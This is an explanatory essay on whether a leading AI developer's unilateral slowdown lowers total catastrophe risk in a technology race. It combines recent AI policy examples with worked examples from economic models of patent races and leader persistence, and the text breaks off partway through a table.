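# When a Leader Slows Down: Does Unilateral Restraint Make a Dangerous Technology Race Safer?

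## What it means for a leader to slow down, and how total risk is counted

In a technology race, several developers work toward the same powerful capability, and the first to reach it gains an advantage over the others. If the technology is dangerous, the developer in front (the leader) can choose to slow down without waiting for a law or an agreement. Some people think this restraint improves safety because it gives the leader time to find and fix problems, while others think it lets someone less careful win the race.

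Today the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence. In *Time* in 2023, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, set out to answer the second view, that if a safer laboratory pauses, the future may fall into the hands of a more reckless one. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has since raised a similar worry. It warns that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy still promises delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue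 strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

### What a leader can slow

A racer slows down when it chooses to advance capability more slowly than it could, whether by delaying the start of one training run or by pausing entirely. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses the term more broadly, to include a general fall in funding, a shift of effort from risky work to other work, and a halt on whole categories of work until people can be confident that the work is safe.

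A single developer has fewer ways to slow down, and Anthropic used three of them in November 2026. It delayed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next system by at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that the time would go to better security and better alignment (getting a model to act in line with human values and intent), and that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Finally, it introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The wait is short, but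 it applies to the use of AI in AI research, where better models speed up the development of their successors.

A leader can also slow down by devoting less computing power to capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a laboratory that divides its computers between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half of the computing goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety, and the laboratory needs 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Halving the capability share lengthens this to 22.1 months. It adds only about four months partly because doubling research computing does not double the pace, and partly because the stock of computers keeps growing, so the slower laboratory has more of them by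 the time it reaches the later stages. These are scenario numbers, not measurements of any company.

A developer that finishes a model but keeps it from customers has not slowed its own capability progress, and may even be pulling further ahead unseen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that see each other's internal progress only after a lag. It finds that a longer lag makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

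### Ways of measuring a lead

"Six months ahead" can mean several things. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates the capability gap, which is the distance between leader and follower on some scale of ability, from the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped completely. Keeping the lead means staying in front until the finish, which a leader can fail to do even with a large initial gap.

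The measures differ because followers learn from leaders. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's findings rather than from its own research. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

The size of a leader's lead depends on the rival, and a company can be months ahead of a foreign rival but only weeks ahead of a domestic one. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic may end up with less than a month of lead to use for alignment research. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers the lead between countries in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that reaching a very low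 risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

### Four channels

Total risk is the probability that at least one racer causes a catastrophe. A leader's slowdown affects it by changing the leader's own risk, who finishes first, the rival's choices about speed and safety, and how long dangerous systems exist.

The case for restraint rests on the leader's own risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for "pacing", which means advancing capability only as fast as safety knowledge or institutions can keep up. The benefit depends on how much developers learn in the extra time, and if they learned nothing, the delay would not improve safety. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan fitted that rate to a scenario, and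 nobody has measured the real one.

However, a leader that slows down is more likely to lose the race. The harm from losing depends on how much more dangerous the follower is. If the two are equally careful, a change of winner does not change total risk.

The rival might copy the leader's precautions, or it might see an opportunity and speed up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports from recruiting experience that other companies adopt a responsible practice once job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Amodei adds that the company in front has more of this influence, but concedes that being in front also accelerates the whole field. Amodei is an interested party, though the concession counts against Anthropic's own strategy.

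The last factor is how long dangerous systems exist. Its effect on total risk depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent, rather than 12, because the later months count only if the world has survived the earlier ones. Gan splits the hazard in two. State hazard comes from having a system of a given ability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each gain in capability. A pause stops the step hazard at once, but the state hazard continues and falls only as safety knowledge grows. A developer that slows down while learning nothing can therefore add to the danger by spending more months at each level of capability.

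### A worked example

The first three channels fit into one line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the leader finishes first, and suppose for now that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. Then

total risk = *p* × (leader's risk) + (1 − *p*) × (follower's risk).

In an example with invented numbers, a leader has a 90 percent chance of finishing first and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The follower has a 10 percent chance of finishing first and a 40 percent chance of causing one if it does. Total risk is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.22.

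Now the leader slows down and halves its own risk to 0.10. Everything turns on what happens to *p*.

| Case | *p* | Leader's risk | Follower's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Slowdown, most of the lead survives | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Slowdown, break-even | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Slowdown, the race becomes even | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
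| Slowdown, follower becomes safer | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Slowdown, follower becomes less safe | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

At *p* = 0.7, the slowdown lowers total risk from 0.22 to 0.19. The leader still wins seven times in ten, and each of those wins is safer by 0.10, which reduces total risk by 0.07. Another two wins in ten pass to a follower whose risk is 0.20 higher than the leader's was before it slowed down, which adds 0.04. At *p* = 0.5, the same calculation gives a reduction of 0.05 and an increase of 0.08, so total risk rises by 0.03 even though the leader has halved its own risk.

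The break-even point is the *p* at which total risk returns to 0.22. Setting 0.10*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.22 gives *p* = 0.6, so this leader's chance of winning can fall from 90 to 60 percent before restraint increases total risk. The leader could give up far more if the follower were less dangerous. At a follower risk of 0.25 instead of 0.40, total risk without restraint is 0.205, and the break-even point drops to *p* = 0.3.

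In the last two rows of the table, *p* stays at 0.7 and the follower reacts. If the leader's example or its published safety work lowers the follower's risk to 0.30, total risk falls to 0.16. If the follower cuts corners to exploit its opening and its risk rises to 0.50, total risk returns to 0.22, its level before the leader slowed down.

A developer's safety work can reduce the risk from a rival by enough to justify losing the race. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which a developer races an opponent that spends everything on capability. Committing fully to safety cuts the developer's chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero, but half of its safety work carries over to the opponent. If the initial risk of disaster is fairly low, the developer still does best by putting everything into safety, because losing to a half-safe opponent is better than an even chance of an unsafe victory.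 Grace thinks the model is probably not very good and offers it mainly as evidence that intuition is a poor guide to these trade-offs.

### When the first finish does not end the danger

The formula counts only the winner's risk, but a follower that finishes second may still build a system that fails. Suppose both racers finish whatever happens, and their risks are independent. Total risk is then the chance that at least one of them fails. With the same numbers, the leader's slowdown lowers it from 0.52 to 0.46. Losing first place no longer adds risk, since the follower was going to finish anyway. But the leader now controls a smaller share of the total risk, and a rise in the follower's risk from 0.40 to about 0.47 would cancel the reduction.

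The choice between these two ways of counting can affect the total risk more than anything else. Gan computes the risk after two rival countries pause together for 24 months. The probability of catastrophe is 7 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example through some defensive intervention, and 79 percent if each country's danger lasts until its own program is complete. Gan states that the first rule is an assumption, not a result. Anyone who argues that a careful leader must win relies on a similar assumption, that the victory also protects people from the loser's systems.

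### Best responses and equilibrium

So far, *p* and the follower's risk have been treated as given. In a real race, they depend on the racers' choices, and each racer takes the other into account when choosing. A best response is the choice that serves a racer best given what its rival does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no racer can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium isn't necessarily safe, because racers weigh their own gains and losses, which may leave out most of the harm to everyone else.

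Grace uses a small game to show how much the best choice depends on the level of danger. Two players each decide whether to build, and a player who builds loses 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster, in which both players lose 10 units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. With no chance of disaster, this is an ordinary arms race, and building is best whatever the other player does. If disaster is certain, nobody should build, even if the other player does. At a 50 percent chance, the best response is to copy the other player. If the other holds back, building yields −1 on average and holding back yields 0. If the other builds, building yields −6 on average and holding back yields −10. Both building and both holding back are therefore equilibria. With these payoffs, copying is the best response when the chance of disaster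 is between 45 and 90 percent. Grace made up the payoffs, and different ones would change that range.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary but that no laboratory can slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. This describes Grace's game only when the risk is low. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also maps combinations of catastrophic risk and capability gap, and finds thresholds above which a country's best response is to pause even while its rival keeps racing.

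### What different kinds of evidence can tell

Economists have studied races to invent since long before modern AI. Their models cover who finishes first and whether a follower tries harder or gives up as the gap changes, but most leave out the possibility of disaster. Newer models add that possibility and a choice of how much to spend on safety, so they cover the leader's own risk and the rival's response, but they rely on assumptions about what each racer wants. Calibrated simulations estimate dates and probabilities for all four channels, including how long dangerous systems exist, but some of their key inputs are guesses. For example, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed in Gan's baseline is a judgment taken from an AI Futures Project scenario.

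Laboratory experiments show how much risk real people take when they are ahead or behind, which provides evidence about how a rival might respond, but the stakes are small. Records from industry and science can show how often leaders stay in front and whether pressure lowers the quality of the work. In some weapons races between states, one side slowed and the other could see it, but there are few such cases, and each had many causes. The conduct of AI developers is the closest match to the question. It can show whether rivals slowed, sped up or copied a precaution, but not how much this changed the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened.

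## Theory: how effort changes with the gap in a race to one prize

Economists' models of races are based on competition for patents, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes most or all of the reward. In these models, how a follower responds when the leader slows down depends on how being ahead helps the leader.

### Races without a lead

In the earliest game-theoretic models, by Loury (1979), Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), and Lee and Wilde (1980), no firm can be ahead. Each firm chooses how much effort to put into research, which sets its success rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if it hasn't already. (Economists call this a hazard rate, but it has nothing to do with danger.) If two firms have success rates *x* and *y*, the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), its share of the combined rate.

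Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains why position does not matter in these races. The races are memoryless, so a firm that has searched for five years without success is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than a firm with the same budget that started today. The models also treat each firm's luck as independent of the others'. If firms were instead uncertain about how much knowledge the discovery requires, and that amount were the same for all of them, a follower could not win without first passing the leader.

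In a memoryless race, a firm that pauses loses only the time it was stopped. Suppose two firms each have a 2 percent chance of making the discovery in any month, and one of them stops for six months. Its rival has an 11 percent chance of making the discovery during the pause. If the rival doesn't, the race resumes on even terms, so the pause lowers the paused firm's chance of winning from 50 to about 44 percent.

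That calculation holds the rival's effort fixed. In Lee and Wilde's version, where firms pay for research until one of them succeeds, the rival slows down too. Grossman and Shapiro (1985) explain in *Dynamic R&D Competition* that a firm with a slower rival can expect to do well at a moderate pace, so it gains less from finishing immediately and spends less on speed.

### When a small lead ends the race

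At the opposite extreme, even the smallest lead is decisive. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a discovery that is profitable for one firm to pursue, but not for two firms that both persist to the end. Each firm works at one fixed speed, and its success rate rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm starts slightly earlier.

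Since both firms gain experience equally fast, the firm that started earlier is the first to reach the point where it would break even against a rival that never quits. From then on it will not leave, and the follower, which is still short of that point, would lose money by staying. The follower can foresee this, so it drops out immediately, however small the leader's head start. Economists call this preemption. It occurs even though discovery is partly luck and the follower might have had almost as good a chance of winning as the leader, because the follower has no way to become the more likely winner.

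This result depends on the leader continuing to work, so it gives a leader less freedom than it seems to. Fudenberg and his coauthors assume that a firm that stops research has left the race for good, so their model does not allow a pause. If a leader could stop for longer than its head start and then return, the same reasoning would favor the rival, and the returning firm would quit.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two firms choose how fast to move toward a finishing line. They take turns investing in progress, and luck plays no part. If one firm is far enough ahead, the other gives up, and the winner behaves as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's pace only at the very beginning, if at all.

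Whether a player is far enough ahead to make its rival give up depends not only on distance but also on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns money into progress. If progress grows with the square root of spending and the players are equally patient, a player who values the prize four times as much as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up. The player closer to the finish may therefore be the one that quits, if the follower values the prize much more.

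Vickers also studies a race in which one player wants only to stop the other from winning. This aim gives the blocking player a considerable advantage, especially when both are far from the finish. A careful developer who mainly wants to keep a reckless one from finishing first would be in a similar position.

A leader that is far enough ahead can ease off up to a point without losing anything. It already moves at the pace it would choose if it were alone, and its rival stays out of the race as long as the gap remains large enough. But that pace is the most profitable one, which is not necessarily safe, and slowing down further may let the rival back in.

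### How followers get back into the race

Fudenberg and colleagues did not think that tiny leads decide most real races, and they looked for conditions that restore competition. One is a research program with separate stages, in which firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can start on the final product. A follower with less experience may get lucky, make that discovery first and then have the better chance of winning. This is leapfrogging, in which a follower passes the leader without first drawing level, and it may even force the former leader out. The follower therefore has a reason to keep working, at least for a while, and a leader that slows down before completing a stage gives the follower more time to get lucky.

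Delayed information has a similar effect. In another of their models, each firm can advance zero, one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Firms see each other's progress only after the period ends. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then proceeds at the slower, cheaper pace. When the firms are level and close enough to the finish, both go fast.

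The interesting case is a lead of one step. Suppose that the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both reach the finish in the same period with equal totals, each has an even chance of the patent. In equilibrium, both firms randomize:

- The leader goes slowly with probability 0.4 and fast with probability 0.6. If the follower sprints, it draws level only when the leader goes slowly, so it expects 0.4 × 50 − 20 = 0, the same as from quitting.
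- The follower quits with probability 0.76 and sprints with probability 0.24. The leader then expects 80 from going fast, and 0.76 × 100 + 0.24 × 50 − 8 = 80 from going slowly.

If this leader promised to go slowly and the follower believed it, the follower would sprint every time instead of 24 percent of the time, because it would expect a net gain of 50 − 20 = 30. With a two-step lead, the same promise would change nothing, since the follower could not catch up in time. The leader needs a lead larger than the follower can close before the leader finds out about the sprint. The shorter that delay, the smaller the necessary lead, and as the delay approaches zero, the smallest lead is again enough.

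In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not too far behind stays in the contest because it can gamble on moves that may bring it level or leave it further behind. The risk here is to the follower's own progress, not to other people. If the moves carry almost no risk, preemption returns.

### A best-of-three contest

A short contest shows how effort can depend on the gap when the follower stays in the race. Two players compete for a prize *V*, which goes to the first to win two rounds. In each round, both spend money at the same time, and each player's chance of winning is its share of total spending in that round. Neither player gets its money back. The solution works backward from the last possible round.

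Let *S* be the player's stake in a round, meaning how much better off it is after winning the round than after losing it. A player that spends *x* against a rival's *y* gains *S* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x* on average, relative to losing the round for free. The best *x* is where one more unit of spending brings in exactly one unit of expected gain:

*S* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1.

**When each player has one win**, the next round decides the race, so each has a stake of *V*. Both spend the same amount, *x*, so the condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = 1, which gives *x* = 0.25*V*. Each player wins half the time, so its expected profit is 0.5*V* − 0.25*V* = 0.25*V*.

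**One win to none.** If the leader wins the round, it gets *V*. If it loses, the score is level, which is worth 0.25*V*. Its stake is the difference, 0.75*V*. The follower gets only a level score if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its stake is 0.25*V*. With *x* as the leader's spending and *y* as the follower's, the two conditions are

0.75*V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1 and 0.25*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1.

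Dividing one by the other gives *x* = 3*y*. Putting this back into the follower's condition gives *y* = 3/64 *V*, so *x* = 9/64 *V*. The leader spends three times as much as the follower and wins the round with probability 3/4.

After the opening round, the winner's expected profit is 43/64 *V* and the loser's is 1/64 *V*. The stake in that round is therefore 42/64 *V*, and each player spends a quarter of that.

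| Score | Leader spends | Follower spends | Total | Leader's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 (level) | 0.164*V* | 0.164*V* | 0.328*V* | 50% |
| 1–0 | 0.141*V* | 0.047*V* | 0.188*V* | 87.5% |
| 1–1 (level) | 0.250*V* | 0.250*V* | 0.500*V* | 50% |

The follower's low spending at 1–0 is an example of the discouragement effect. The follower is as strong as the leader and values the prize as much, but it spends little because winning the round would only bring it into an expensive, even contest. Its expected profit is only 1/64 *V*, so a fixed cost of 2 percent of the prize would make it quit.

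If the leader loses its lead, total spending rises from about 0.19*V* to 0.50*V*, and the follower's own spending rises more than fivefold. The follower's spending rises much less if the leader eases off but keeps its lead. If the leader at 1–0 halves its spending and the follower knows this in advance, the follower's best response is to raise its own spending by about a third, from 0.047*V* to 0.062*V*. However little the leader spends, the follower never has a reason to spend more than 0.0625*V* while it is a win behind.

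Halving the leader's spending has a larger effect later in the contest. The leader wins the round 53 percent of the time instead of 75, and its chance of the prize falls from 87.5 to about 77 percent. Total spending in that round falls, but the players are more likely to end up level, so expected spending over the rest of the contest rises from 0.31*V* to 0.37*V*.

### Stages with luck in each

The same pattern appears in richer models where research takes time. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers 1987) finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap closes. Vickers had already solved an early version, a tug-of-war in which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. When the firms are level, each works at the same rate. At a gap of one stage, the leader keeps up that rate and the follower works half as hard. At a gap of two, the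 leader works at half the original rate and the follower at an eighth. The leader's chance of completing the next stage first is two thirds at a gap of one and four fifths at a gap of two, compared with one half for each firm when they are level.

Few real competitions are a tug-of-war, so Vickers also computed a race in which the first firm to complete three stages wins. Each effort rate below is the rate at which a firm completes stages, and the firm's running cost is half the square of that rate.

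| Stages left for leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (level) | 0.299*V* | 0.299*V* |
| 2 and 3 | 0.308*V* | 0.190*V* |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.359*V* | 0.359*V* |
| 1 and 3 | 0.170*V* | 0.069*V* |
| 1 and 2 | 0.378*V* | 0.250*V* |
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.667*V* | 0.667*V* |

A leader with one stage left works at 0.378*V* if its rival has two left, and wins about 80 percent of the time. If the rival catches up, the leader's effort rises to 0.667*V* and the rival's rises from 0.250*V* to the same level. If the rival is two stages behind, the leader works at only 0.170*V*, although it is just as close to the finish. The leader still works harder than the follower at every gap.

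Grossman and Shapiro reach similar conclusions for a two-stage race with more general costs. They prove that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower draws level. In their model, a firm raises its effort until the cost of a little more speed equals the gain from a breakthrough. A breakthrough wins the prize for the leader but only draws the follower level, and a level position is worth less than half the prize because both firms will then compete hard to win.

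The effect of taking the lead is less certain. A firm that completes the first stage is closer to the reward, which makes it speed up, but it may also face a weaker rival, which lets it slow down. Grossman and Shapiro simulated many combinations of costs, prizes and discount rates. The leader usually sped up and the follower usually slowed down or quit, and the follower never worked harder after falling behind. However, they also constructed an example in which the follower does work harder, so the discouragement effect is typical of this model but not guaranteed.

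In Grossman and Shapiro's race, a leader that slows down but keeps its lead makes the follower slow down a little too. As in Lee and Wilde's race, the follower has more time, and hurrying is expensive. In the best-of-three contest, the follower instead spends a little more, because each round ends after one burst of spending and the follower must take advantage of the leader's weak effort at once. Restraint can therefore raise or lower the follower's effort at first. In both models, though, the follower becomes more likely to catch up, and competition is much more intense once the two are level.

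A leader can also lose its lead by sharing what it knows. Grossman and Shapiro consider a leader that licenses its first-stage result to the follower. Licensing saves the follower from repeating the work and can raise the firms' combined profits, but it also takes both firms straight to the most intense phase of the race. Diffusion would have the same effect on the race, but the leader would earn no license fee.

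### When the leader relaxes and the follower works harder

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, finds the reverse pattern. Here a firm can make the discovery at any moment, and its success rate depends on both its current effort *u* and its accumulated knowledge *z*:

success rate = *λu* + *γz*^*ψ*.

Research adds to knowledge, and some knowledge fades over time. The parameter *λ* sets how much current effort matters and *γ* sets how much past work matters, so the race is memoryless when *γ* = 0. Each extra unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the success rate if the exponent *ψ* is 1, and more than the unit before it if *ψ* is greater than 1.

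With *ψ* = 1, the follower spends more than the leader at every pair of unequal positions. The leader's knowledge gives it a good chance of success even if it spends little, so it cuts back to save money and accepts a smaller lead. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. In one simulation, the leader starts with one and a half times the level of knowledge at which both firms would eventually settle, and the follower starts with none. The leader lets its knowledge run down while the follower builds its own. The leader has an 86 percent chance of winning if the race ends almost immediately, but a 72 percent chance over the whole race.

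A follower's spending in Doraszelski's model also depends much more on its own knowledge than on the leader's. A leader that slowed down for safety would lose some of its advantage, but it would not set off the surge of effort that follows a lost lead in the best-of-three contest. Doraszelski's follower is already working hard, while the follower in that contest makes little effort because it is behind.

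Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with *ψ* = 1 and half with *ψ* = 2, and excluded a few percent that had numerical problems. The follower outspent the leader in every remaining case with *ψ* = 1. With *ψ* = 2, it did so at all positions in only 13 percent of cases. When knowledge has increasing returns, a follower with little knowledge tends to hold back at first and tries to catch up only after it has built up enough. Even so, the gap closed from all positions in 68 percent of the cases with *ψ* = 2, partly because knowledge fades and the leader has more of it to lose.

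### What decides between the two patterns

The two patterns differ because past work helps the leader in different ways. In a race with stages, it lets the leader work on the last stage, but the leader still has to do that work to win. The leader has more to gain from effort than the follower, who cannot win with its next success. In Doraszelski's model, past work keeps giving the leader a chance of success without further effort, so the leader has less need to keep working. The follower can win without catching up first, so all of its effort can go toward winning.

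Doraszelski acknowledges that much depends on the formula adding current effort to past knowledge, which means a firm with enough knowledge would win without further effort. If each were useless without the other, the leader would have a stronger reason to keep working, and the results would move back toward those of the races with stages. In Doraszelski's reading, the few available studies of industries are more consistent with followers trying to catch up than with followers giving up.

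Which model best fits a technology depends on whether a leader that stopped work would still have a good chance of finishing first. A drug company with several compounds already in trials might. An AI developer that has to train another, larger system probably would not, so the models of races with stages are the closer match. AI research also gets faster as AI systems improve, which resembles Doraszelski's case of increasing returns, where a follower that is short of knowledge holds back. Both points suggest that a large lead in AI would discourage a follower and that the follower would come back into the race as the lead vanished. This is an argument by analogy, since neither model was fitted to AI.

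Effort also depends on the size of the prize. In the model with delayed information, a more valuable patent makes a follower that is one step behind more likely to sprint. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the follower is most likely to quit when the prize is small and fixed costs are high. In one of Doraszelski's examples, a firm cuts its spending as its rival gains knowledge, but if the prize is a hundred times larger, it raises its spending instead. A leader should therefore expect a rival to be less discouraged by falling behind when the rival values the prize enormously.

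The loser's reward can also change the race. Doraszelski finds that if the loser can copy the discovery immediately and earn as much as the winner, the race becomes a waiting game, in which both firms do too little research because each benefits from the other's work.

### Danger and hidden positions

In these patent-race models, a firm's effort endangers nobody, so inferring total risk from effort requires a further assumption about how speed affects safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, research exposes both firms to a common hazard, which gives a follower a reason to hold back apart from its chances of winning. Gan also adds a shared hazard to a contest for a prize, and finds that when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

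Most of the results also require firms to know where they stand. Grossman and Shapiro assume that each firm learns immediately when its rival completes a stage. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study races in which each firm's information is private and changes over time. A real follower might give up because it overestimates the gap, or keep racing because it does not know it is far behind. A leader that keeps its best results secret may therefore fail to discourage its rival. But if it also slows down in secret, its rival cannot respond to the slowdown.

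In these models, competitors choose their effort rationally. The follower bases its effort on what a level race would be worth to it, not on pride, fear or overconfidence.

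## Theory: whether leaders stay ahead when innovation continues

A patent race ends with one discovery, but most technologies keep improving, so a leader that slows down today might regain its place later. However, the winner of one round starts the next with the best product. The former leader's chances depend on leader persistence, the tendency of whoever is ahead now to stay ahead in later rounds.

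### Why an incumbent keeps investing

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery compared an incumbent, which has a market to itself, with a challenger that can enter only by patenting a new technology. They treated the race for the patent as an auction, which the firm willing to spend the most is certain to win. Gilbert explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) that the incumbent keeps its monopoly if it wins. If the challenger wins, the two firms usually have to compete, which lowers their combined profit. The incumbent therefore has more to lose than the challenger has to gain.

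For example, suppose winning the patent is worth 100 to the incumbent. If the challenger wins, it gets 90 and the incumbent is left with 5. The incumbent will pay up to 95 for the patent and the challenger only 90, so the incumbent wins and keeps its monopoly. The economist Kiedaisch applies this mechanism to a long sequence of innovations and finds that incumbents do all the research and stay ahead.

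The result may not hold if there is more than one way into the market. Vickers points out that the incumbent must then win every patent, because the challenger needs only one to enter. With two such patents, the incumbent in the example would have to pay 90 for each, or 180 in total, to protect a gain of 95, so it would do better to let the challenger in.

### Why an incumbent may be overtaken

Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, assumed instead that research is uncertain, so spending more raises a firm's success rate but doesn't guarantee success. The incumbent earns its old profit until someone succeeds. If the incumbent succeeds, part of its new profit only replaces the old one. The challenger has no old profit to replace, so it gains more from speeding up its research. Economists call this the replacement effect. It is absent from the auction because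 the challenger would take the patent immediately if the incumbent did not, so the incumbent would lose its old profit either way.

The replacement effect is decisive when an innovation is drastic, meaning so much better than the old technology that the winner takes the whole market. Reinganum proved that in this case the challenger always invests more than the incumbent.

A numerical case shows how uncertainty can reverse the auction's result. Keep the same prizes, and let the incumbent earn 6 a year from its old product. Both firms discount future money at 10 percent a year. If the incumbent's success rate is *x* and the challenger's is *y*, their expected values are

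incumbent: (6 + 100*x* + 5*y* − *kx*²/2) / (0.1 + *x* + *y*)

challenger: (90*y* − *ky*²/2) / (0.1 + *x* + *y*).

The number *k* sets how expensive fast research is. Each firm chooses the rate that is best for it, given the other's choice.

| Research | Incumbent | Challenger | Incumbent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain (auction) | Bids up to 95 | Bids up to 90 | 100% |
| Uncertain and slow (*k* = 2,000) | 0.025 successes a year | 0.039 successes a year | 39% |
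| Uncertain and fast (*k* = 20) | 3.12 successes a year | 3.05 successes a year | 51% |

When research is slow, the firms wait more than 15 years on average for a discovery, so the incumbent has a lot of old profit to protect and the challenger works harder. When research is fast, the average wait is only two months, so the old profit will soon disappear anyway, and the incumbent again works slightly harder than the challenger. The two work equally hard when each has a success rate of one discovery a year.

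The size of the innovation also matters. If the old product remains a good substitute, so that a winning challenger gets only 30 and the incumbent keeps 20, the incumbent wins 59 percent of the time even with slow research. Gilbert notes that one can easily find plausible examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the challenger.

Vickers argues that Reinganum gave too much weight to uncertainty, because the two models also differ in the order of moves. The auction is equivalent to a race in which the incumbent commits to its spending before the challenger does, whereas Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. Gilbert and Newbery later constructed an example in which the firms chose simultaneously, there was no uncertainty about research, and the challenger was more likely to win.

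Commitment also matters in Etro's *Innovation by Leaders*. If the incumbent can commit to its research in advance and anyone may enter the race, the replacement effect disappears and the incumbent invests more than any outsider. Holding back would not preserve its old profit, because outsiders would increase their own research to make up for it. By the same logic, a leader that slowed down in such a market would lose its lead without delaying the discovery.

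### When gaps grow and when they shrink

In a continuing race, the lead can vary in size, so there are more positions than incumbent and challenger. Economists call a race one of "increasing dominance" when the leader tends to pull further ahead. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) finds that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the two firms' combined payoff, although several other effects also influence it.

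Each firm's effort depends on what it has at stake. Suppose one more step of lead would add 5 to the leader's profit and take 2 from the follower's, raising their combined profit. The leader has more at stake, so it works harder and the gap tends to grow. If the step would instead add only 2 for the leader and cost the follower 4, combined profit would fall. The follower then works harder and the gap tends to shrink.

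When competition for customers is fierce, firms with equally good products earn very little, so combined profit is more likely to rise with the gap. Vickers finds that intense competition can make one firm increasingly dominant over a series of patent races, while milder competition can lead firms to take turns leading. Gilbert describes a similar result by Jan Boone (2000), in which the most efficient firm places the highest value on a new process if competition is aggressive, and the least efficient firm does if competition is weak. A leader that gives up its place in a fiercely competitive market therefore risks falling further and further behind its successor.

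Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, models two firms that innovate repeatedly. Unlike in the tug-of-war, effort need not rise and fall smoothly with the gap between them, and competition is not generally fiercest when they are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to make its lead durable, and also when it is behind and wants the lead back. In this model, a leader cannot count on the discouragement effect to stop its follower from investing. A leader that slows down may also lose more than a few months if it was close to a lasting lead.

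### Races where followers must first draw level

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) rules out leapfrogging but lets a follower draw level with a single success, however large the gap. Followers can also catch up by imitation, at a rate that does not depend on their own research.

In this model, firms usually do the most research when they are level with each other. Competition keeps their profits low, and a successful innovation lets one of them escape that competition. Firms that are already ahead have less to gain from another step.

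In the simplest version, a firm can lead by at most one step, and the leader does no research. The table shows the solution when the leader earns 1 a year, the follower earns nothing, and level firms earn a third each. It uses the paper's baseline interest rate and research costs.

| Rate of catching up by imitation (per year) | Success rate of each level firm (per year) | Average time for a follower to draw level | Share of time spent level | Advances in the best technology (per year) |
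|---|---|---|---|---|
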